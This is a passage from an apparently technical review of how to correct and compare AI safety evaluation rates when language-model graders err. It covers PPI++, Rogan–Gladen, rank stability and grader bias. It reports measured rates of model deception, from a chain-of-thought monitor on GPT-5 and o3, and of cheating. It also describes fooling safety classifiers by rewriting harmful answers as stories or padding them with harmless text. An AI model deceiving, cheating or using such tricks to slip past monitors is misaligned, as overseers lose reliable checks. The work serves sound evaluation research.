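| Weak grader, true rate 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

In the first row, all three methods beat the human labels alone. In the other two rows, only PPI++ does, and with the weak grader its advantage is too small to appear in the table. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the grader is imperfect but better than chance.

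Their simulations agree with the theory. They generated sets of 2,000 outputs, gave human labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and tried graders with sensitivities and specificities from 0.6 to 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. With the weakest grader, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. When only 1% of outputs (about 20) had human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased.

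The next test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the calibration set. The two language-model graders predicted the votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely constrained the rate. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. But a rate near 50% estimated from 41 to 49 human labels alone has an interval only about 23 to 26 points wide, so PPI++ avoided Rogan–Gladen's very wide intervals without any visible benefit from the graders.

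#### A grader that sees nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case where J really was zero. They studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as wrong items in the cart. The check flagged a conversation only if the agent crashed, failed to reply or broke a fixed rule, and did not use the quality scores that a language model had given the conversations.

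If the check flags neither good nor bad conversations, s and f are both zero and the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. More flags would not necessarily help. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the same check flagged 121, all because the agent had not replied, so the total gave no information about cart errors. The evaluator then has to use the human labels or find a better signal. Zhang and colleagues found one in the notes that the language model had written about suspected bugs. It had written such a note in 125 of 220 conversations, and the check had not used any of them.

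### When the calibration set comes from somewhere else

To correct a rate, PPI++ needs human labels on a random sample of the outputs being scored. But evaluators often reuse labels from an earlier test or a public benchmark, where the true rate may be quite different.

Suppose half of the outputs in an old calibration set are harmful, and the model now under test has a true rate of 10%. The example grader flags 47.5% of the old set, which is 2.5 points too few, and 13.5% of the new outputs. PPI adds the missing 2.5 points and reports 16%, which raises the overestimate from 3.5 points to 6. In general, PPI is off by (1 − J) times the difference between the true rates in the two sets. PPI++ does worse because it gives more weight to the old set's human-labeled rate.

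The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the true rate of harmful outputs differs between the two sets, provided that s and f are the same in both. It uses the old labels only to estimate s and f, which don't depend on how many outputs are harmful. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. In their simulations, PPI became biased as soon as the true rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen did not.

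The choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen therefore depends mainly on where the human labels come from. If they cover a random sample of the outputs being scored, PPI++ is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples and doesn't assume that error rates carry over. If they come from other outputs, Rogan–Gladen is the only one of the two that can work, and the evaluator has to argue that the grader's error rates are the same on the new outputs. An evaluator who uses one calibration set for two models has to make this argument for both.

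### What the calibration set must contain

The safest calibration set is a probability sample of the outputs being scored, in which every output has a known chance of selection. If evaluators label only the doubtful cases, the error rates they measure describe only those cases. They are tempted to do this because most outputs are easy refusals and human labels cost money. Checking doubtful cases is still the better way to find out why a grader fails.

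The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* compares three language models as graders of emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, to misbehave on unrelated questions as well. The author generated 400 responses from one such model and had the three graders score them by the same rule. GPT-4o called 9.85% of the responses misaligned, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 5.75% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.50%. The author then labelled 100 responses by hand, many of them chosen because the graders disagreed or gave a score close to the threshold.

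The hand labels helped explain the disagreement. GPT-4o's flags were mostly right, though it missed some cases, and Llama-3.1-8B missed far more. But the author warns that the sample is "not a population estimate" and does not use it to correct the three rates. Putting s and f from those 100 responses into the Rogan–Gladen formula would treat all 400 as borderline.

Using the grader's own labels to select outputs for human labeling does similar damage, even when the choice within each group is random. Suppose people label 200 flagged outputs and 200 passed ones from the 1,000 in the first section's table, of which the grader flags 22%. On average, 164 of the flagged outputs will be harmful and 36 harmless, while 5 of the passed outputs will be harmful and 195 harmless. Pooling all 400 gives s = 97% and f = 16%, when the real values are 90% and 5%. The correction would then turn the reported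 22% into about 8%, although the true rate is 20%.

Here the evaluator can correct the mistake because the chances of selection are known, which they wouldn't be if someone had picked "hard cases" by eye. Flagged outputs make up 22% of the test, and 82% of them are harmful. Passed outputs make up the other 78%, and 2.6% of them are harmful. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the test gives a harmful rate of 0.22 × 82% + 0.78 × 2.6%, or 20%.

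#### How many labels, and of which kind

Since f matters more than s when the true rate is low, an even split between harmful and harmless outputs wastes labels. Lee and colleagues derived a rule for dividing them. In this section's notation, the ratio of harmless to harmful outputs should be about

m₀ / m₁ ≈ [(1 − p) / p] × √[ f / (1 − s) ].

The suggested first step is a pilot with about ten harmful and ten harmless outputs, because s and f are unknown at the start. For the example grader and a reported rate of 6.7%, 400 labels would then be split nearly 10 to 1, with 363 going to harmless outputs and 37 to harmful ones. This split reduces the calibration set's contribution to the 95% margin from ±3.5 points to ±2.6.

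An evaluator can follow this rule only with outputs whose type is already known, for example from earlier labelling, because nobody knows whether a new output is harmful until someone has read it. A random sample of outputs from a model that seldom fails is mostly harmless, so it comes close to the recommended split without planning.

The number of labels also depends on the method. The figures below assume a random sample, the example grader and an unlimited supply of graded outputs.

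| Goal (95% margin) | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of 2%, within 1 point | about 750 | about 580 | about 2,600 |
| True rate of 20%, within 2 points | about 1,540 | about 500 | about 740 |

When the true rate is 20%, using the grader with PPI++ saves two thirds of the human work. At a true rate of 2%, it saves less than a quarter because most of the grader's flags are false positives, and the saving shrinks further as the rate approaches zero.

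### When error rates are known only within bounds

When an evaluator knows s and f only roughly, the simplest approach is to calculate the corrected rate at the extremes of their ranges. Suppose the reported rate is 6.7%, the grader's sensitivity (s) is between 80% and 95%, and its false positive rate (f) is between 3% and 6%. The corrected rate is lowest, at 0.8%, when s and f are both at the top of their ranges, and highest, at 4.8%, when both are at the bottom. This range leaves out sampling error in the reported rate, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the grader.

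*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such bounds into the estimate itself. It starts from maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, s and f that make the observed human and grader labels most probable. Chen and colleagues showed that this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. With few human labels, however, it can produce implausible values of s and f. The constrained version restricts both to fixed intervals and finds the best fit within them.

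The intervals may come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues computed them from the same human labels. They used 75% intervals, which narrow as labels accumulate. Using the intervals lowers the variance of the estimate, but biases it if an interval misses the real error rate.

The basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A second version, which groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best competitor, mostly when there were few human labels. In these best cases, the typical error (the square root of mean squared error) fell by about 5% and 16%. The larger gain from grouping suggests that identifying where a grader is unreliable helps more than estimating its average error rates more precisely.

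### GPT-5's deception monitor

A reader might want to correct the deception rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI ran a monitor over conversations representative of real use. The monitor checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for deception, such as claiming to have done something it has not. It flagged about 4.8% of responses by o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of those by the GPT-5 reasoning model. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%.

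A reported rate can be corrected by multiplying it by the monitor's precision, which removes the false positives, and dividing by its sensitivity, which restores the misses. Each model needs its own precision, because precision depends on how many of the responses are deceptive and so differs between models with different rates if the monitor treats both alike. The monitor's errors appear to make almost no difference when the same precision is wrongly used for both models, which gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5.

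Suppose the 81% precision holds for o3's responses. Then 19% of the 4.8% that the monitor flags are false positives. These make up 0.9% of all o3's responses, which puts the false positive rate f at about 0.96%. If s and f are the same for GPT-5, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns its flagged rate of 2.1% into a deception rate of (2.1 − 0.96) / (84 − 0.96), or 1.4%. Precision falls to 55% because GPT-5 has fewer real cases, so applying the 81% to GPT-5 would overstate its deception rate by almost half.

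The card doesn't show which model's responses, if either, the 81% precision applies to. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the internal dataset or the share of its conversations that were deceptive, and the false positive rate, f, can't be calculated without that share. If half the conversations were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. If a tenth were, the rate would be 2.2%. The monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, so even a 2.2% false positive rate would make the corrected rate negative. Either less than about a tenth of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor has a lower false positive rate in ordinary use than it had on the dataset.

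What a reader can do is try several false positive rates, keeping the sensitivity at 84% and both error rates the same for the two models:

| False positive rate | o3, corrected | GPT-5, corrected | Precision for o3 | Precision for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.41% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 92% | 81% |
| 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 81% | 55% |
| 2.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 60% | 5% |

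GPT-5 does better than o3 in every row, and its advantage grows with the false positive rate. Its own deception rate is far less certain, ranging from 2.5% to close to zero as the false positive rate varies by only two points. OpenAI could narrow that range by having people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses from each model. The flagged responses would give the monitor's precision for each model, and the unflagged ones would show how much deception the monitor misses in ordinary use.

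## When does the order of models survive?

A ranking of models can be right even when every rate in it is wrong. If the grader's error is constant, models A and B have reported rates of f + Jθ_A and f + Jθ_B, and subtracting one from the other removes f:

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B).

If J is above zero, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher reported rate, apart from chance variation in the sample. The reported gap is J times the true gap. The example grader, with J = 0.85, turns a true gap of 10 points into 8.5, and a weak grader with J = 0.2 turns it into 2. The gap disappears when J is zero. The order reverses when J is below zero, because the grader then flags harmless outputs more often than harmful ones.

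An evaluator who needs only the order of the models can skip the Rogan–Gladen correction. When s and f are the same for both models, the correction divides both the gap and its sampling error by J, so a significance test gives the same result with or without it. The evaluator still needs human labels to check that this condition holds and that J is positive.

### Why ratios change

Developers often compare models by ratio, for example by saying that a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one. Even constant error distorts ratios, because both reported rates include the same f. If the true rate falls from 4% to 2%, the example grader's reported rate falls from 8.4% to 6.7%, so a halving looks like a 20% reduction.

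When f is above zero, the ratio between two models' reported rates is always closer to 1 than the ratio between their true rates. Gray Swan's cheating rates for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) differ tenfold. If a grader with s = 0.90 and f = 0.005 had produced those figures, the true rates would be about 0.3% and 8.4%. The models would stay in the same order, but their rates would differ 25-fold. A grader preserves ratios only when f is zero, because each reported rate is then s times the true one.

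Comparisons between gaps do survive. If the reported gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, the true gap is also twice as large, because J multiplies both. Celsius temperatures work the same way. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10, even though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

### How many more outputs a ranking needs

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. With n outputs per model, the standard error of the reported gap is

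√{ [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n }.

To detect the gap reliably, an evaluator needs it to be some fixed multiple k of this standard error. Setting J(θ_A − θ_B) equal to k standard errors and solving for n gives

n = k² [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / [J²(θ_A − θ_B)²].

A perfect grader has J = 1 and reports the true rates. If the bracket is about the same size for both graders, the imperfect one needs 1/J² times as many outputs, which is 1.4 times as many for the example grader and 25 times as many for the weak one (s = 0.60, f = 0.40).

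The bracket stays about the same only for mid-range rates. At low rates, false positives push the reported rates up towards the mid-range, where sampling error is larger. The table gives the number of outputs needed per model for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level (k = 2.8), with separate samples for the two models.

| True rates compared | Perfect grader | Example grader | Weak grader |
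|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 30% | about 1,250 | about 1,760 | about 39,000 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 | about 3,790 | about 237,000 |

To rank the safer pair of models, the example grader needs 3.3 times as many outputs as a perfect grader, and the weak grader needs 208 times as many. The weak grader ranks the pair correctly on average, but few evaluators could run a test large enough to show this.

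Counting a prompt as failed when the grader flags any of its outputs shrinks gaps much further. In the earlier example with 100 outputs per prompt, a true gap of 9.5 points shrank to a measured gap of three points.

### When nobody knows the error rates

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied what an evaluator can learn about a ranking from the grader's labels on unlimited outputs, without human labels. For two-level scores, such as harmful or harmless, they proved that constant error and a positive J are enough to determine the order of the models.

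A line of possible reported rates from 0% to 100% illustrates the proof. A model that never misbehaves sits at f, a model that always misbehaves sits at s, and every other model sits between them, at a distance from f proportional to its true rate. Without human labels, nobody knows where f and s are, but a model further along the line still has a higher true rate.

Suppose three models have reported rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. Very different graders could have produced them:

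| Grader | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| s = 0.50, f = 0.05 | 11% | 33% | 78% |
| s = 0.90, f = 0.10 | 0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Model C's true rate could be anywhere from under 40% to almost 80%, but A is always the safest and C the least safe.

The second part of the theorem covers graders that are also being evaluated and may favour their own outputs. It requires at least two graders and four models, and each grader must treat all models except itself alike. The method works because it uses only comparisons between gaps in the reported rates. Suppose models A and B grade each other, and both grade C and D. Grader A reports misbehaviour rates of 30% for C, 50% for D and 42% for B, which puts B 60% of the way from C to D. Grader B reports 10% for C, 18% for D and 16% for A, which puts A 75% of the way. A therefore misbehaves more often than B,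 although its reported rate is much lower.

Real rankings match the true order less closely than the theorem predicts. Vossler and colleagues had two weak graders, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mark answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions with a known answer key. They compared the resulting order of models with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaging the two graders' scores gave a correlation of 0.72. Finite samples and grader error that differed between models could both have lowered the correlation.

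### Scales with three or more levels

Many safety graders use three or more levels. Vossler and colleagues proved that the order of models may then be impossible to recover from the grader's labels, even with constant error and unlimited data.

Take a scale on which a refusal scores 0, partial compliance 1 and full compliance 2. A lower average score means a safer model. The grader gives these labels:

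| | Refusal | Partial | Full | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Model B | 62% | 5% | 33% | 0.71 |

Model B looks slightly safer. Now suppose the grader always recognizes refusals and full compliance but labels only half of the partial cases correctly. A harsh grader scores 40% of partial cases as full compliance and 10% as refusals. A lenient grader does the opposite. Either one could have produced the labels above, from different true behaviour:

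| | True refusal, partial, full | True average score |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grader, Model A | 45%, 50%, 5% | 0.60 |
| Harsh grader, Model B | 61%, 10%, 29% | 0.68 |
| Lenient grader, Model A | 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.90 |
| Lenient grader, Model B | 58%, 10%, 32% | 0.74 |

Model A is safer if the grader is harsh, and Model B is safer if it is lenient. The grader makes the same mistakes on both models, and grading more outputs would not correct them.

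On a two-level scale, the grader's mistakes can move a model only along a line. With three levels, the shares add up to 100%, so each model is a point on a plane, and the grader's behaviour on the three kinds of output sets the corners of a triangle around the models. Different triangles can enclose the same points. Tilting the triangle changes how much a "partial" label counts compared with a "full" one, which can swap the order of two models that are close together. Models that are far apart may keep their order under every plausible triangle.

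Merging levels after grading may not solve the problem. If an evaluator counts both partial and full compliance as harmful, the lenient grader flags 60% of the partial cases and all of the full ones. Its sensitivity is then 71% for Model A, whose compliance is mostly partial, and 90% for Model B. Merging has made the error differential, although it was the same for both models on the three-level scale. It would help more to have people check how the grader treats partial compliance, because that decides the order here.

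Ordinary error bars leave out this kind of uncertainty. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems scored on three levels, Vossler and colleagues found that a common type of 95% interval for a model's rank contained the reference rank only 54% of the time. Their method, which averages over many possible graders, reached 56% when it assumed constant error, 72% when it allowed some variation between models and 90% when it allowed a lot. The same graders produced the reference ranks with access to the official solutions, so those ranks are not fully independent.

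### A wrong answer key that all models share

Some tests score models against a fixed answer key. A mistake in the key affects every model's score, and much of that error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another.

Suppose two models, A and B, answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 250. Only A is right on 90 and only B on 60, so A leads by 3 percentage points. Now suppose a random tenth of the answer key is wrong, so that right answers to those questions are marked wrong. If both models are graded with the same key, a bad entry on one of the 600 questions lowers both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. Only bad entries on the 150 questions where the models differ can change the gap, and they give it a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3.7 questions.

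If each model instead had its own set of bad entries, each of the 1,350 right answers could be marked wrong independently. The standard deviation of the gap would be √(1,350 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 11 questions, three times as large as with shared bad entries. In both cases the average gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7.

*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate errors on real models. In one of its tasks, models predict how a program's running time or memory use grows with its input. A measuring tool produced the answer key, which matches human labels on 84% of a sample for time and 82% for memory. When the researchers corrupted about 15% of the key, the gap between two models' scores varied 1.8 to 3.0 times as much with separate errors for each model as with shared errors.

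The researchers then counted how many pairs of models changed places in each combination of two tasks, two measures (time and memory) and three kinds of corruption. In eleven of the twelve combinations, at most 3 pairs did, out of 45 or 66. In the twelfth, where the researchers had moved the key's memory answers one step towards lower use, 9 of 66 did. A shared error in the key cancels out only to the extent that the models answer alike, and almost 60% of Llama 4 Scout's mistakes had been answers one step too low, the highest share of any model. The corrupted key marked many of those answers right, so Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5% while every other model's fell.

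Safety tests contain both kinds of error. All models share the prompts and the grading instructions, so an instruction that wrongly counts some harmless requests as violations works like a bad answer key. Such an instruction can still count against one model more than another, as may have happened to GPT-5.5 with the translation requests. A language-model grader also makes random errors, which are independent across models because it grades each model's outputs separately. The formula for n already accounts for these random errors because they are part of the variation in the reported rates.

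### What a high rank correlation can hide

Search engine researchers have compared many systems under different assessors. In TREC, a series of evaluations, systems find passages for a set of queries, and assessors grade how relevant each passage is. Researchers can replace the human assessors with a language model and check whether the order of systems changes. They usually measure agreement between the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that both assessments put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

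*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes two studies that compared system rankings based on LLM judgments with rankings based on human judgments. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to reassess systems from the 2021 evaluation and got a tau of 0.86 between the two rankings, but they still argued against abandoning human assessment. Upadhyay and colleagues got a tau of 0.89 on 75 systems from 2024, using an automatic tool called UMBRELA, and concluded that it could replace fully manual judgments.

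Clarke and Dietz objected that some of the systems were so poor that any assessor would have put them last. Without the weakest 15, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means about 150 pairs swapped order. Dropping 15 systems removes 1,005 pairs but only about ten of the swaps. Those easy pairs had raised tau without testing the grader much.

Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings ordered roughly a quarter of pairs differently. UMBRELA's top system came fifth under human assessment, and the human assessors' top system came sixth under UMBRELA. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be sampling error, because people judged only 27 queries. Correlations also tend to be lower among systems with similar scores, even if the grader is no worse at judging them.

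A rank correlation therefore depends on how widely the systems are spread in quality as well as on the grader. Adding a few very poor systems to the test would raise the correlation, even with the same grader. A customer choosing among the three safest models on a leaderboard needs the correlation among models of that quality or, better, the gaps between their scores, with error bars.

### Flipping labels and correcting them

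Another way to test a ranking is to flip some of the grader's labels at random and see whether the order of models changes. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with jailbreak prompts built around local crimes, institutions and conflicts in ten countries. Its grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 82.9% of 700 jailbreak responses. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations, flipping labels at rates based on the observed disagreement. The rankings stayed close to the original, with mean Spearman correlations of 0.933 to 0.975 depending on the assumed error rates.

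The gap formula predicts most of this result. If random flips affect every model at the same rates, the error is constant and can change the order only by chance. The models' scores were also far apart. Among the ten large international models, the average attack success rate ranged from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, each based on 4,500 prompts. Only neighbours such as GPT-5.4 at 47.1% and Gemini 3 Flash at 50.0% were close enough for chance to change their order.

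Choi and colleagues note that the simulations do not rule out systematic bias, and their comparison of graders gives some reason to suspect it. They measured agreement on 500 jailbreak responses with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 scored 0.84 with each other, but only 0.59 and 0.69 with the human labels. Mistakes that two graders share are unlikely to be random, although some of the difference may come from the human labels, since one person per country provided them.

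People can test for systematic bias directly by correcting the grader's labels and ranking the models again. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether image generators get facts right, such as how a lens bends light, and it includes a human-correction analysis. A grader checks each picture against a checklist, and the picture passes only if it meets every required item.

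People also labelled 480 of the pictures, about 80 from each of six generators. With a failed item counted as a positive, the grader had a precision of 92.1%, a sensitivity of 80.2% and an accuracy of 94.5%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.8% and a J of about 0.78. If both error rates were the same for every generator, the grader would keep the generators in the same order but shrink the gaps between their item failure rates by about a fifth.

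The pooled figures can't show whether the error rates were the same for each generator, and separate figures would be imprecise. With 80 pictures, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of ±11 points even if every label is correct. A human check of this size could expose a large bias towards one generator, but it could not confirm the order of two generators a few points apart.

### When identical requests give different rankings

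A grader can also rank the same answers differently when it scores them again. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a language model read partial solutions to arithmetic problems and estimate the chance that each was correct. They ranked the four solutions to each problem by these estimates, then repeated the measurements in the same session. Across 31 groups of four solutions, the median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90 they had set before collecting the data.

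The estimates themselves typically changed by only 0.007 between repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1. But on about 84% of the problems the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, and in the typical group the two closest estimates differed by less than a billionth. With so little difference between solutions, tiny changes in the estimates changed their order. Even when Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging over as many as 748,000 requests, the typical correlation reached only 0.57.

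In a second experiment, the model ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, and the researchers sent the same requests again at least 24 hours later. The complete ranking was identical in 78 cases, short of the required 99. First place was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates kept their order. The rankings probably changed because providers process many users' requests together, and the make-up of each batch slightly changes the calculation. The delay was not the cause, since repeats within a day matched about as often (80.5%) as repeats across days (80.0%).

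These rankings compared single answers, so the 0.40 does not mean that the order of models on a leaderboard based on thousands of outputs would change. Random changes of verdict lower J, and if they affect all models equally, they shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. But two models with nearly equal true rates are in the same position as the four solutions, and repeated grading won't separate them.

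Voting over repeated verdicts reduces random error, but it can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had a grader pick the better of two responses in 29 tasks, and it took 11 votes on average to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. For ranking models, new outputs are usually a better use of the same grader calls. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, J is 0.8, and comparing mid-range models takes about 1.6 times as many outputs as with a perfect grader. Eleven votes per output would remove nearly all of that error but require 11 times as many calls. Voting makes more sense when outputs are expensive to produce, as with long agent tasks.

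*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured this noise by having GPT-4o mini grade 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. The benchmark's developers advise reading the ranking as a few broad tiers.

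## When does grader error reverse a comparison?

A grader with constant error and a positive J keeps models in the right order. If s or f differs between two models, the safer one can end up with the higher reported rate. How large the difference must be follows from the equation for p. For models A and B,

p_A = s_Aθ_A + f_A(1 − θ_A) and p_B = s_Bθ_B + f_B(1 − θ_B).

Write Δ for A's value minus B's, and a bar for the average of the two. A difference between two products splits exactly into one part for each factor, so s_Aθ_A − s_Bθ_B = s̄Δθ + θ̄Δs. The false positives split in the same way into −f̄Δθ + (1 − θ̄)Δf. Adding the two lines, with J̄ for s̄ − f̄, gives

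Δp = J̄Δθ + θ̄Δs + (1 − θ̄)Δf.

The term J̄Δθ is the true gap, shrunk by the average J. The rest comes from the grader treating the two models differently, and it vanishes when error is constant. If J̄ is positive, the reported order is wrong when θ̄Δs + (1 − θ̄)Δf has the opposite sign to Δθ and

|θ̄Δs + (1 − θ̄)Δf| > J̄|Δθ|.

Suppose model A fails 6% of the time and model B fails 10%. The grader catches 90% of each model's failures, but it wrongly flags 9% of A's harmless outputs and only 5% of B's, perhaps because A's refusals are longer. The reported failure rates are then 13.9% for A and 13.5% for B, so the safer model looks slightly worse. The true difference in failure rates lowers A's reported rate relative to B's by 0.83 × 4, or 3.3 points, but the difference in false-positive rates (f) raises it by 0.92 × 4, or 3.7 points. With 1,000 outputs per model, an evaluator would call this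 a tie, although B fails two thirds more often than A.

### Why false positives do most of the damage at low rates

In this example θ̄ is 8%, so a one-point difference in f moves the reported gap by 0.92 points, while a one-point difference in s moves it by only 0.08 points. The difference in f has a larger effect because false positives can occur on the 92% of outputs that are harmless, while misses can occur only on the other 8%.

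The next table shows, for pairs of models whose true rates are four points apart, how much f or s would have to differ between the two models to make them look equal. The error rates are otherwise those of the example grader (s = 0.90, f = 0.05).

| True rates | Extra false positive rate on the safer model | Or: lower sensitivity to the less safe model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 3.4 points | 68 points |
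| 6% and 10% | 3.6 points | 34 points |
| 48% and 52% | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 88% and 92% | 28 points | 3.7 points |

When two models seldom fail, a difference of a few percentage points in f between them is enough to reverse the comparison, whereas s would have to be far lower for one model than for the other. When both models fail very often, a difference of a few points in s is enough, and f would have to differ greatly.

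A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still reverse their comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a grader that is 80% accurate on each of two models, both of which fail half the time. The reported rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first model and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second, so J is 0.60 for both. The grader is stricter with the second model. When s and f both rise by the same amount, the decomposition adds that amount to the reported gap, whatever the true rates are, and J does not change. An evaluator therefore has to compare s and f separately.

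### Response style

Models write in different styles, and graders react to style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge* with 100 answers to harmful requests, half of them harmful and half safe. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as news and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels for the stories all matched the originals, so rewriting the answers as stories had not changed which ones were harmful.

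Four safety graders labelled the originals and the stories. The last two columns below apply the measured error rates to a model with a true rate of 10%.

| Grader | Originals | Stories | Reported rate, original style | Reported rate, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | s = 0.88, f = 0.22 | s = 0.64, f = 0.14 | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | s = 0.50, f = 0.10 | s = 0.30, f = 0.04 | 14.0% | 6.6% |
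| LLaMA Guard 3 | s = 0.96, f = 0.12 | s = 0.98, f = 0.18 | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| WildGuard | s = 0.98, f = 0.12 | s = 0.88, f = 0.06 | 20.6% | 14.2% |

Eiras and colleagues stress the misses, which for HarmBench's classifier rose from 12% to 36% of harmful answers when the answers were written in a storytelling style. For a model that fails on 10% of prompts, however, those extra misses lower the reported failure rate by only 2.4 points, while the smaller fall in false alarms (f) lowers it by 7.2. This classifier would give about the same rating to a storytelling model that fails on 29% of prompts and a plain-spoken model that fails on 10%. LLaMA Guard has the opposite bias and would make the storytelling model look worse. Each error rate comes from only 50 answers, so these figures are rough.

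Padding had a larger effect. When the researchers put harmless answers before and after each original, WildGuard flagged none of the padded versions, though it had been the most accurate of the four graders on the originals. They present this as an attack on the grader, but it also shows that harmless surrounding text can outweigh the harmful part.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer. One answer was a copy of the other with an apology and a refusal added at the start. Any harmful content was the same in both, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the original by 49.

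Their second test, which was closer to a real evaluation, paired answers from two different models and added the apology to every answer from one model. That model's win rate moved by more than two points with nine of the 11 graders, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo. A 15-point shift would be enough to raise a model's win rate from 45% to 60%.

The order in which a grader saw the two answers mattered even more, with shifts of up to 29 points. Running each comparison in both orders can cancel that effect but not the effect of apologies, because an apologetic model's answers contain them in either order. Graders that agreed more often with people were not reliably better at ignoring apologies. A panel of three graders with partly opposing biases did better than single graders, though Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologies still had some effect on its judgments. All 11 graders date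 from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

### Graders that judge as the model does

Differential error can also arise when a grader and the system it grades make the same mistakes. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, studied this in web search, where a system ranks passages and a grader scores the relevance of the top ones. They built an ideal system by sorting the passages by human relevance labels. On queries from 2019, the ideal system scored 0.892 out of 1 when graded with human labels, and the best system that used a language model for sorting scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the same queries, the ideal system scored 0.864 and the language-model system scored 0.947.

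This reversal likely occurs because sorting and grading are the same task. When the sorting model wrongly rates an irrelevant passage as relevant, the grader tends to make the same mistake, so the language-model systems fill their top places with passages the grader overrates. A preference for machine-written prose does not explain the reversal. Balog and colleagues had another Gemini model rewrite the passages for 4,000 pairs of queries and passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the rewritten passages as more relevant. A similar reversal could happen in a safety test if the grader and the tested model make the same mistakes about what is harmful.

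Graders seem to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, without knowing which model had written them. Each model ranked its own answer higher than a panel of the other graders did. This effect persisted for seven of the eight when the researchers removed the ranking criteria, and it shrank slightly when they named the models. Because the panel consists of language models, the study measures disagreement with other graders, not error against human labels.

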